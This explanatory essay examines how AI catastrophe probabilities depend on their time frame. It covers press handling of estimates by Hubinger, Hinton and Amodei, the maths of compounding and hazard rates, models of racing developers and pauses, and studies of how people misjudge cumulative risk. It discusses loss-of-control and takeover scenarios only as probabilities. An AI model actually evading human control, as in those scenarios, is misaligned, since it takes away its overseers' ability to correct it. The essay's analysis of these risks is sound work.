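# How the Time Frame of an AI Catastrophe Probability Affects Judgment

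## How the chance of an AI catastrophe is stated over time

An AI catastrophe probability is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. People in the field often call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some of the best-known researchers and executives have publicly given estimates, mostly between 10% and 25%, which journalists repeat widely.

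The probability of an AI catastrophe means little without a time frame. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is a far more pressing danger than a 10% chance within a century, and the same danger has a much smaller probability over a month than over a decade. Experiments on floods, driving and medicine suggest that people judge the same danger differently depending on the period over which its probability is stated.

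### What a complete statement contains

Suppose a phone's owner has a 2% chance of cracking the screen in any month that begins with the screen whole. This is a *per-period risk*, the chance that an event happens within one short unit of time, such as a month or a year, given that it has not happened before. If the owner keeps the phone for 24 months, those months are the *horizon*, the length of time (or the end date) that a stated probability covers. The *cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one crack within the horizon. Compounding the monthly chance, rather than adding 2% 24 times, gives a cumulative risk of about 38%.

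The *exposure unit* is what a risk figure is "per". In the example it is a month, but the owner could also measure risk per drop. If every drop has a 2% chance of breaking the screen, no matter who drops the phone, somebody who drops it once a month has the 2% monthly risk, while somebody who drops it five times a month has a monthly risk of nearly 10%.

The term "AI catastrophe" needs a definition because it covers very different events. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "catastrophic risk" for harm such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. Extinction would be several orders of magnitude worse. Loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, might at first kill nobody. A researcher can therefore consistently give a 20% chance of loss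 of control and a 5% chance of extinction.

Many statements also depend on a condition. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if people build it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what people want. *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction. It gives extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

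To turn either of these into a forecast for a particular decade, a reader must also know how likely the condition is to be met in that decade. Someone who sees a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, and an 80% chance of extinction if it does, should put extinction within those ten years at about 20%, provided that the harm follows quickly and nothing else could cause extinction. Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Low figures also depend on the condition. A forecaster who gives a tiny probability of extinction by 2032 may trust such systems to be safe, or may doubt that anyone will have built them by then.

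### Thresholds and safety cases

Engineers in older industries routinely state the unit of exposure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. They also cite British nuclear rules, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

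These limits are *risk thresholds*, stated levels of likelihood and severity of harm above which an activity may not go ahead or needs more safety measures. AI companies have relied mainly on *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability that trigger safety measures. Companies set these without stating a probability of harm. A developer can defend its decision to release a system with a *safety case*, a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it.

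Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they advise companies to decide mainly by capability thresholds because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A capability threshold has no time frame. However, they want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, so explaining why a capability threshold was set at a given level still raises the question of time frame.

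Even careful work can easily leave out the time period. In one of Koessler and colleagues' examples, a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor uses the system's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. The increase is for one deployment, but the example doesn't give the period it covers. An increase of that size over the first month would be much worse than the same increase over the system's whole life.

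Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk more explicitly. In their sample safety case, it is a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The sample case also has a limited life. It allows for a year of expected improvement from sources such as better prompting and supporting software, and the developer must prepare a new case once the system has used up that allowance. Buhl and colleagues offer the case as a sketch of the format and do not argue for the particular number.

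### Hubinger: above 10% within a decade

Public statements about extinction are rarely so complete. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and gave a probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who said extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years".

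The three colleagues each gave a different time frame, and only Hubinger attached a probability to his. Axios summarized their statements as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That matches Coxon's time frame, but Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, about six years longer.

Several outlets reported Hubinger's figure with its ten-year period, as Hall (2026) did in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* and Stanciuc (2026) did in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Stanciuc also noted that it was a personal estimate. The headline and summary of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) give the percentage without the period. In a television interview on OPB, the presenter spoke of a "roughly 10 percent chance" of the end of humanity, omitting both the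 period and the words "more than".

Chen (2026) made a worse error in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combining Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date and attributing the result to Coxon, although the key points under the headline keep the two men's statements separate. If the risk were the same every year, this change of horizon would raise the implied annual risk from about 1% (10% over ten years) to about 2.4% (10% by the end of 2030).

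Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes Hubinger as writing that "the risk from present models is low", citing Anthropic's latest Risk Report. He was worried instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

Both statements can be true because they concern different systems. "Low" applies to the models that existed in September 2026, while the 10% applies to everything that anyone may build before September 2036. A cumulative risk need not build up evenly, and on Hubinger's account most of the 10% would come from systems that did not yet exist. For example, a hypothetical risk of 0.1% in each of the first three years and 1.5% in each of the next seven gives a total of just over 10%. Dividing Hubinger's 10% by ten to get a 1% chance of extinction in the coming year would attribute to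 him a view that he never stated and that is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about present models.

### Hinton: 10–20%, over twenty years, thirty years or no period

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won the 2024 Nobel prize in physics, has given several figures, which the press has sometimes conflated. In a newspaper interview that Today in the Markets reproduces, Hinton said he would tell governments that there was a 10% chance that "these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". Here he clearly specified both the event and the period. Bensinger and colleagues quote the same sentence, along with an April 2024 answer in which Hinton put "the existential threat" at more than 50% without giving a period.

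Newspapers reported the range of 10–20% at the end of 2024. The Irish Examiner's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* gives it as the chance of human extinction within the next three decades. The article puts only the percentages in quotation marks and states the three decades in its own words, so it is weak evidence that Hinton himself named thirty years. His directly quoted words support a time frame of twenty years for his earlier estimate of 10%.

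The same article presents the new range as a rise from that earlier 10%. If that 10% was the figure Hinton gave for twenty years, the article is comparing estimates for different periods. At a constant yearly risk, 10% over twenty years becomes about 15% over thirty, which is the middle of the new range. In that case, his estimate of the yearly risk had not clearly risen. ZME Science avoids the mismatch by applying the earlier 10% to thirty years as well, but that is not what Hinton said in the interview.

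Later versions of the estimate also vary in event and period. In a broadcast interview that Fortune reported, Hinton gave a "10% to 20%" chance that AI systems "will take over". He named no period and called the figure a "wild guess". A takeover might lead to extinction, but it is a different event. *Are we creating alien beings?*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session, reports that Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years and warned that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) still gives the extinction figure with its period of three decades.

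By September 2026, at least one prominent account had dropped the thirty-year period from Hinton's estimate. Axios's article on the extinction debate gave Hubinger's figure for a decade alongside Hinton's 10–20% with no time frame. A reader would naturally take Hinton to be the more worried of the two. But if the risk is spread evenly over thirty years, Hinton's range comes to roughly 3.5–7% per decade, well below Hubinger's figure. Hinton holds these numbers loosely, so the exact conversion deserves little weight, but which man appears more worried depends on whether the period is included.

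### Amodei: 25% with no date

At an event in September 2025, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance "that things go really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). The quoted words include no date and no defined event.

News outlets supplied their own descriptions of the event behind the Anthropic CEO's estimate. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly' with AI* interpreted the estimate as covering a wider class of outcomes, including threats to "societal systems" and badly misused AI. Windows Central described it as a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". These interpretations range from severe social damage to the death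 of everyone.

The time frame of Amodei's estimate is harder to infer. His 25% and 75% add up to 100%, so he was probably dividing the whole future of AI into a good and a bad outcome, which would make the time frame open-ended. But he may have had a nearer date in mind. Without an end date, readers can't convert the 25% into a yearly risk or compare it properly with Hubinger's figure.

A news report has room to state how bad an AI catastrophe would be and when it might happen. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance, from a survey of 272 experts, that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm "that could kill millions in the next five years". The estimate is a little awkward because it combines two outcomes.

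### From the public figure to a decision

The same coverage also mixes units of exposure. Axios conveyed how a 10% risk sounds outside the AI companies by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger would think about one flight, but the one in ten applies to a whole generation of aircraft over all its years of service, and the aviation limit of one in a billion is per flight-hour. The comparison conveys alarm, but readers can't tell from it how much stricter aviation is.

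Politicians use the figures as stated. In a letter to the British politician Andy Burnham, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's post the week it was published and called for a new multinational treaty on AI, Gaydio reported. If the yearly risk were constant, "above 10% within a decade" and "above about 1% a year for ten years" would describe the same danger, and Jones could have based the same letter on either. This raises the question of why the wording would change a decision.

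## Converting between yearly and cumulative risk

The formula for converting between yearly and cumulative risk is short, but it rests on assumptions that fit AI poorly, so a correct calculation can still give a misleading figure.

### Compounding

Let p be the risk in one year, given that the event has not happened before, and suppose that p never changes. The chance of getting through the first year without the event is 1 − p. The chance of getting through the second year as well is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The cumulative risk P is the rest:

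P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% a year, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, which leaves a cumulative risk of 9.6%.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% |

A common shortcut is to multiply the yearly risk, p, by the number of years, n. For 1% a year over ten years, this gives 10%, which is close enough for most purposes. Over thirty years it gives 30% instead of 26%, over a hundred years 100% instead of 63%, and over 150 years an impossible 150%. Multiplication overstates the risk because it counts the full 1% in every year, even in futures where the catastrophe has already happened. With two years at 10% each, the second year's 10% applies only to the 90% of futures that got through the first, so the total is 19% rather than 20%. The excess is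 roughly half of (np)², which is half a percentage point when np is 10% and about four points when it is 30%.

The formula also runs backwards:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 10% risk within a decade is about 1.05% a year, and a 10% risk within a century is about 0.1% a year. Dividing the total risk by the number of years gives nearly the same answers here, but it understates the yearly risk when the total is larger. A 50% risk within ten years is 6.7% a year, while division would give 5%.

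The formula also works when p is the risk per month, per flight or per deployment, as long as n is the number of months, flights or deployments.

### The hazard rate

A year is an arbitrary unit, and the choice of unit slightly changes the cumulative risk. A 1% risk in each of 12 months gives a total of 11.36%. Dividing the same 12% equally among 365 days gives 11.31%, and using even shorter periods hardly changes the result. As the periods get shorter, the total approaches 1 − e^(−0.12), where e is about 2.718.

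The figure of 12% a year in that limit is a *hazard rate*, the rate at which an event that has not yet happened occurs at a given moment. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the *cumulative hazard*, H, and the probability of at least one event is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies this to AI, calculating that a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability P converts back to a cumulative hazard H by the formula H = −ln(1 − P), so a 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

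A hazard rate can be greater than 1 because it is not a probability. At a hazard rate of 1.20 a month, the chance of catastrophe within a month is about 70%. Hazards are also easier to work with than probabilities, because the hazards of successive periods add up. If better safety work halves the hazard throughout a period that carried a 75% risk, the cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.693, and the risk falls to 50%, not 37.5%.

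### When the hazard changes

The formula with H holds even if the hazard rate rises and falls, because H is the total hazard over the whole period. A 10% risk over thirty years corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, whether the danger is spread evenly or comes all at once. The total alone does not determine the risk in any particular year.

Suppose that the whole 10% risk is spread evenly over the three years after developers first build superintelligence. The risk in each of those years is about 3.5%. Someone who knows only the thirty-year total and assumes a constant rate will calculate 0.35% a year, which is too high for 27 of the years and only a tenth of the actual risk in the other three.

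The rise is much steeper in Gan's model, which follows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's example, the probability of an irreversible loss of human control over those 18 months is 75%.

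In Gan's version, the hazard starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.20 a month, with about three quarters of the total hazard falling in the last three months. Spreading that total evenly would give 0.077 a month, which is about sixteen times the starting hazard and a sixteenth of the final one. On these figures, the risk over the first 15 months is about 29%. If the world survived them, the risk over the final three would be about 65%.

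These numbers follow from assumptions and are not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from the example and assumed that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range. Gan also assumed that AI speeds up AI research, so that the upper half goes by in three months and most of the danger falls in that period. Anyone who expects both steeply rising danger and accelerating progress should expect risk to be similarly concentrated in time. A constant monthly rate would then be a poor summary, even if the total were much lower than 75%.

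### When nobody knows the hazard

The calculations so far have assumed that the yearly risk is known. For AI it isn't, and this uncertainty changes the calculation of cumulative risk.

Suppose the yearly risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The 50-year risk is 4.9% at the lower rate and 63.6% at the higher one, so the overall 50-year risk is the average of the two, 34.2%. Averaging the yearly rates first and compounding the result, 1.05%, over 50 years gives 41%, which is too high.

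Averaging the yearly rates first overstates the cumulative risk because, at 2% a year, the catastrophe has often already happened by the later decades, and further risk in those years adds nothing. At 0.1% a year, it has rarely happened by then, so the longer the world goes without a catastrophe, the more likely it is that the lower rate is the true one. The average risk therefore falls over time, even though neither possible rate changes. Fifty years without a catastrophe would reduce the chance that the rate is 2% from one half to about 28%, and the risk in the following year would then be about 0.63%.

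The difference between the two methods depends heavily on the time horizon. For a single year, the average of 1.05% is exactly right. Over ten years, the methods give 9.6% and 10.0%, a difference that hardly matters for numbers this rough. Over 500 years, they give about 70% and 99.5%.

Converting cumulative risk back to a yearly rate produces the opposite error. The correct 34.2% converts to a constant yearly rate of 0.83%, which understates the first year's risk of 1.05%. A long-run estimate from an uncertain forecaster can therefore make the near future look safer than the forecaster believes it is.

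This example also assumes that years without a catastrophe are good evidence about the rate. That is true for a danger that has been present all along, but years in which nobody has built superintelligence provide little evidence about how dangerous it would be. A forecaster worried about future systems should therefore not lower an estimate much just because today's systems have caused no catastrophe.

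### Several developers

If several companies could each independently cause the same catastrophe, their hazards add. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. One company at that cap has a hazard of about 0.01 a month, which creates a risk of about 11% over a year. Three such companies have a combined hazard of about 0.03 a month, or 0.36 over the year, which is a risk of about 30%.

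Shared causes make the combined risk smaller than it would be if the causes were separate. For example, three companies might each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the causes are separate, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If all the risk comes from a flawed training method they share, and the flaw would cause a catastrophe at all three companies or at none, the chance is 10%, and adding their risks together would count the same risk three times. If half of each company's risk comes from the shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance is 19%.

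Companies' risks can also depend on a shared unknown, such as how hard alignment is. If there is an even chance that each company's yearly risk is 1% because alignment is easy or 19% because it is hard, each company still has an average risk of 10%. But the risk from all three is about 25%, a little below the 27% it would be if the risks were independent. As with uncertain yearly rates, the combined risk is lower because more than one company may fail in the hard case, and a second failure doesn't add to the chance of at least one.

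Whatever causes the companies' risks share, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is between the riskiest company's probability and the sum of all the probabilities. For three companies at 10% each, the chance is between 10% and 30%.

These calculations treat each company's risk as fixed, but competition may change it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the main calculation, the industry's total hazard at any given level of research effort does not depend on the number of companies. But the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three, because each company puts a larger share of its computing power into capability research. With four or five companies, it is 81%. The size of this effect depends on the assumed prize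 and on a model fitted to the 75% figure. If a new competitor makes the others hurry, adding its hazard to their earlier hazard will understate the total.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

Compounding a yearly probability assumes that risk accumulates with time. Some AI risks may work this way, but others may arise from each advance in capability, however long that advance takes.

*State hazard* is danger that builds up with time spent at a capability level. For example, the longer people use a widely deployed AI system, the more opportunities it has to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is danger that comes from each advance to a higher level, when developers train a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and compares the two hazards to those of mountaineering, where climbers are at risk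 every day they spend at high altitude and on every stretch they climb.

The speed of AI development affects the cumulative risk. Suppose AI has to pass through ten capability levels. Each advance carries a step hazard of 0.01, each month at a level carries a state hazard of 0.005, and developers spend one month at each level. The ten steps contribute 0.10 and the ten months contribute 0.05, so the cumulative hazard is 0.15 and the risk is 14%. If developers spend two months at each level, the ten steps still contribute 0.10, but the twenty months also contribute 0.10, so the cumulative hazard rises to 0.20 and the risk to 18%.

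Gan writes the same thing for capability that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

H = ∫ h(F) / v(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here F is the level of capability, v(F) is the speed of progress at that level, h(F) is the state hazard per month, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Dividing h(F) by v(F) gives the state hazard per unit of capability gained. Slower progress raises this hazard because it means more months at each level, but it leaves the step hazard unchanged because speed does not appear in the second term.

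On its own, this formula makes slowing down look harmful because it leaves out safety research, and the usual reason for slowing down is to give that research time. In Gan's full model, safety knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard at every later level, and a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all remaining hazard. A twelve-month pause at the start of the scenario adds only 0.018 of cumulative hazard, because the first systems are not very dangerous. The knowledge gained in those months cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The overall risk falls from 75% to 40%.

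The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment of what government-enforced risk limits would achieve, so it is not independent evidence that a pause works. Gan represented those limits as a pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match that judgment. The model's contribution is to show how the effect of a pause depends on its timing. At the end of the full-speed scenario, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause then would add roughly thirty times as much hazard as the year-long pause at the beginning.

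Under step hazard, a yearly risk figure depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the total risk is 10% and comes entirely from advancing to superintelligence. If the advance takes ten years, the average risk is about 1.05% a year. If it takes 18 months, the average is 6.8% a year. The total risk is the same in both cases, so a fall in the yearly figure may mean only that progress has slowed.

Some estimates give the risk from a single event rather than the risk over a period of time. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects historical comparisons that might suggest a starting estimate for the danger from AI more capable than people. He treats some of them as yearly risks, such as an asteroid strike, and others as the risk from a single event, such as the invention of a threatening technology. He therefore reports separate figures for ten years, for fifty years and for a single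 event.

By his rough weighted average, a threatening invention has about a 4% chance of causing extinction. If the dangers of five such inventions were independent, the compounding formula, applied per invention instead of per year, would put their combined risk at about 18%. To convert that to a risk per decade, a reader would need to know how many of the five will arrive in the decade and how soon after arrival each would do its damage.

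### The Stern Review's 0.1%

In 2016, news outlets around the world reported a cumulative extinction risk that had been correctly converted from a yearly risk, but nobody had estimated the yearly risk.

The 0.1% yearly chance of extinction comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Its economists used it to decide how much weight to give the welfare of future generations. They saw no ethical reason to count people for less merely because they will live later, and gave future welfare slightly less weight only because those people might never exist. The number was a background assumption in their economic model, not an estimate of the risk of extinction from climate change.

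In the main text of *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote that the review had "suggested" a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%. This was accurate but easy to misread. A full-page quotation in the same report called the number an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman traced how the report used the figure.

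News coverage soon dropped the conditional "if". The Atlantic built an article around the comparison. Its first version, which survives in Naharnet's *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely*, presented the figure as the risk of extinction from climate change or accidental nuclear war. Fortune (2016) said readers were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a fatal car accident. It compared a 9.5% chance of extinction in the next century with a lifetime chance of 1 in 120 of dying in a crash, which it gave as 1.2% (1 in 120 is 0.83%). It also described the 9.5% as "annualized", although the figure came from converting a yearly risk into a risk over a century.

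A critic on Tumblr pointed out that the 0.1% was a modeling assumption. Within days, the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford group to which most of the report's authors belonged, published an erratum conceding the point and linking to the critique. The Atlantic rewrote its article and added a note explaining that it had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as a scholarly estimate. Sandman noticed that the note mistakenly gives the yearly chance as .01, or 1%, instead of .001.

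A yearly risk of 0.1% does compound to 9.5% over a century, since 1 − 0.999^100 is 9.5%. Mehta (2016), in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article*, objected to comparing this figure with the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, because a hundred years is longer than a human life. The objection is right in principle but changes little. By Mehta's figures, Americans then alive had 43 more years to live on average. Over 43 years, 0.1% a year comes to 4.2%, and the press's yearly car-death rate of 1 in 9,395 comes to 0.46%. Extinction is still about nine times as likely as dying in a car crash, compared with eleven times when the periods differ.

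Mehta also objected to the assumption of a constant rate, but his correction is mistaken. He argued that because such catastrophes happen only once every few centuries, the risk must be lower in the early years and rise later, so he cut the yearly figure by two thirds. Rarity alone doesn't make an event less likely in the early years. At a constant rate, an event that happens once every 300 years on average is as likely next year as in any later year, provided it hasn't happened by then. The early risk is below average only if something makes it so. For example, AI risk may start lower because it depends on technology that does not exist yet, but asteroid risk has no such cause.

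His warning about rounding is more useful. A yearly risk rounded to 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which gives a risk over a century of 4.9% to 13.9%. Converting 0.1% itself gives 9.5%, which looks more precise than the rounded yearly figure.

The assumption of a constant rate becomes absurd over longer periods. At exactly 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving another 10,000 years. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that the risk soon falls close to zero for good, the chance of survival rises to about one in ten. The Stern Review needed only a simple rate for weighing future welfare. The 75% in Gan's model is likewise an input to a scenario, and a reporter who converted it into the public's risk of losing control of AI next month would repeat the mistake of 2016.

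### Which conversions are safe for AI

Some conversions require no assumption about when a catastrophe would happen. The probability of a catastrophe over a longer period is at least as high as over any shorter period within it, so Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade implies more than 10% within twenty years. It does not imply any minimum for the next twelve months, for which his estimate could be close to zero.

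If the same person gives estimates for two horizons, the risk in between follows exactly:

risk in the later period = (P₂ − P₁) / (1 − P₁)

A forecaster who gives a 2% chance of catastrophe within three years and 10% within ten is implying an 8.2% chance in the last seven years if none occurs in the first three. This holds however the risk rises or falls within each period. The forecaster also expects the average yearly risk to rise from about 0.7% in the first three years to about 1.2% in the last seven, which can't be worked out from the ten-year figure alone.

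Compounding at a constant rate is reasonable over a short period in which little changes. It may be a fair way to convert a monthly risk into a yearly one for a single AI system whose abilities, users and safeguards stay much the same all year. It is harder to defend for a whole industry that releases stronger systems every few months. If a forecaster can state the risk for each coming year, the sum of those risks still gives an upper limit on the cumulative risk, even if they vary from year to year.

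Other conversions need a stated model of timing. They include turning a figure for a decade or a century into a risk for next year, extending a ten-year estimate to a century, and turning a risk per deployment or per advance into a risk per year. At a minimum, anyone making these conversions should state when dangerous systems are likely to arrive, how fast progress will be, and whether the danger continues after they arrive. Gan's 75%, for instance, includes no danger after the 18 months.

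Comparing Hinton's estimate with Hubinger's requires this second kind of conversion. If Hinton's 10–20% is spread evenly over thirty years, he looks less worried than Hubinger. But if he expects most of the danger within the first ten years, his figure for that decade could be nearly the full 10–20%, and he could be more worried than Hubinger. No formula can determine which is right without information about when Hinton expects the danger to come.

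## How people estimate the total of a repeated risk

Since at least the early 1970s, psychologists have given people the risk for a single event or period and asked them to estimate the total over several. Without help, very few people get the total right. Some answer with the yearly figure or something near it, which is usually far too low. Others multiply the yearly figure by the number of years, which is too high, though often only slightly.

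| Yearly risk and period | Correct total | Yearly figure left unchanged | Yearly figure multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% over 50 years | 22% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1% over 10 years | 9.6% | 1% | 10% |
| 4% over 5 years | 18% | 4% | 20% |
| 12% over 10 years | 72% | 12% | 120% |

If a risk stays at 1% a year, the total over ten years is about 9.6%. Someone who gives 1% as the ten-year total underestimates it by a factor of nearly ten, while someone who multiplies 1% by ten gets 10%, which is only slightly too high.

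### Events made up of several parts

A house goes thirty years without flooding only if it avoids a flood every year, and it floods at least once if there is a flood in any year. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) studied how people judge both kinds of event. Participants chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that people judge the probability of the whole series to be too close to the probability of each event in it, so they overestimate the chance that every event will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

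If the risk of a flood is 1% a year, the chance of at least one flood in thirty years is 26%, and the chance of none is 74%. Estimates pulled toward the yearly figures of 1% and 99% understate the chance of a flood and overstate the chance of none, so both errors make the danger look smaller.

*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) cites a similar result from 1969. People were much less willing to bet on one event than on four events that all had to happen, even though the odds of winning were the same. For example, a single 41% chance is as good as four 80% chances that must all come up.

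Fischhoff asked for numerical estimates instead of bets. Most participants saw sets of three spinners, each with a black sector, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. That chance can't be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner. For example, if the three chances are 60%, 35% and 71%, the right answer is about 15%, and anything above 35% is impossible. Fewer than half of the participants consistently kept to this limit, and even those who did tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

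Fischhoff tested spinners because a survey sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency had used a pair of them to explain the danger from hazardous waste. One spinner showed the risk of exposure and the other showed the risk of death after exposure. People in focus groups had said they were satisfied with this format, but Fischhoff's results suggest that many of them would have misjudged the combined risk.

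People may therefore overestimate the chance of an AI scenario in which several things must go wrong in turn, and underestimate a small risk that recurs every year. However, the experiments used bets and spinners with known odds, and nobody knows the odds of the steps in an AI scenario.

### Contraception, natural disasters and strokes

Later studies used risks that build up over years. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) summarizes several of them. In 1990, Shaklee and Fischhoff asked people about the chance of avoiding pregnancy with different contraceptives. Only half realized that this chance falls the longer a couple relies on the method, and they often underestimated how fast it falls. The others thought it stayed the same, rose, or went up and down.

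Shaklee and Fischhoff's participants also failed to notice that a small difference in short-term risk can become a large one over time. McCloy and colleagues illustrate this with two drugs that carry a 1% and a 3% yearly risk of a side effect. Over ten years, the total risks are 10% and 26%, so the gap grows from two percentage points to sixteen. Someone comparing two AI safety plans by their yearly risks could overlook a similar difference in long-term risk.

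Doyle (1997) ran four studies on contraception and natural disasters. In one scenario, participants read that a natural hazard had a yearly probability of 0.005 of hitting their house, also stated as five homes in every 1,000. They estimated the chance of being hit at least once, or of not being hit at all, over periods from one month to 50 years.

16% of participants failed to see that the probability of being hit must rise with time, and 25% failed to see that the probability of escaping must fall. Failures were more common on the contraception questions, at 28% and 50%. The principle is the same in all four cases, so both the topic and the direction of the question seem to matter. Results from one topic may therefore be a poor guide to how often people would make the same mistake about AI.

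Most of Doyle's participants calculated their answers rather than guessing, but they used the wrong method. The most common way to estimate the chance of being hit at least once was to multiply the yearly probability by the number of years. This gave some participants answers above 100%, and others abandoned the method when their answers got that high. Nobody used the correct method for this question, and only two people used it for the chance of never being hit.

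Some patients also multiplied in *Older people's understanding of cumulative risks when provided with annual stroke risk* (Fuller, Dudley and Blacktop, 2004), a study of 81 patients aged 66 to 97. A researcher described a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and two treatments, one that left a yearly stroke risk of 4% and one that left a risk of 12%. The participants then marked on a picture of 100 people how many would have had a stroke after five and ten years.

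Most participants multiplied the annual risk by the number of years. For a 4% annual risk over five years, this gives 20 people in 100, close to the correct 18. For a 12% annual risk over ten years, many participants marked all 100 figures, when the right answer is 72. But answers varied widely. Estimates for the 4% risk over five years ranged from 2% to 100%, and ten people put the ten-year total for the 12% treatment below 20%. Up to 13 of the 81 participants could not answer.

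Factors other than arithmetic may explain some of this variation. Fuller and colleagues suggest that people play down health risks that seem distant, and that personal experience of stroke may have raised some estimates. They also did not ask the patients, half of whom were 81 or older, how long they expected to live. Patients who assumed that many of the 100 people would die of something else first would have had reason to mark fewer strokes.

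### Explanations of the errors

A common explanation for low estimates is anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe how people often estimate a number by starting from a value at hand and adjusting it. If they start from the yearly risk and adjust too little, their estimate of the total will be too low. This fits Bar-Hillel's result and the responses of the people who knew which way the probability moved but not how far.

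Anchoring explains less well why some people do not adjust at all. They may believe that a 5% risk is a fixed property of the drug or the house, however long the exposure lasts.

Carlson and Yates found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone or B alone, which is impossible. The participants had not misread "or" as "one but not both", and their answers looked as if they had averaged the two likelihoods. Someone who averaged ten yearly risks of 1% would estimate the total at 1%. They would give the same estimate if they believed that the total stays the same however many years it covers, so estimates can't distinguish the two explanations when the risk is the same every year.

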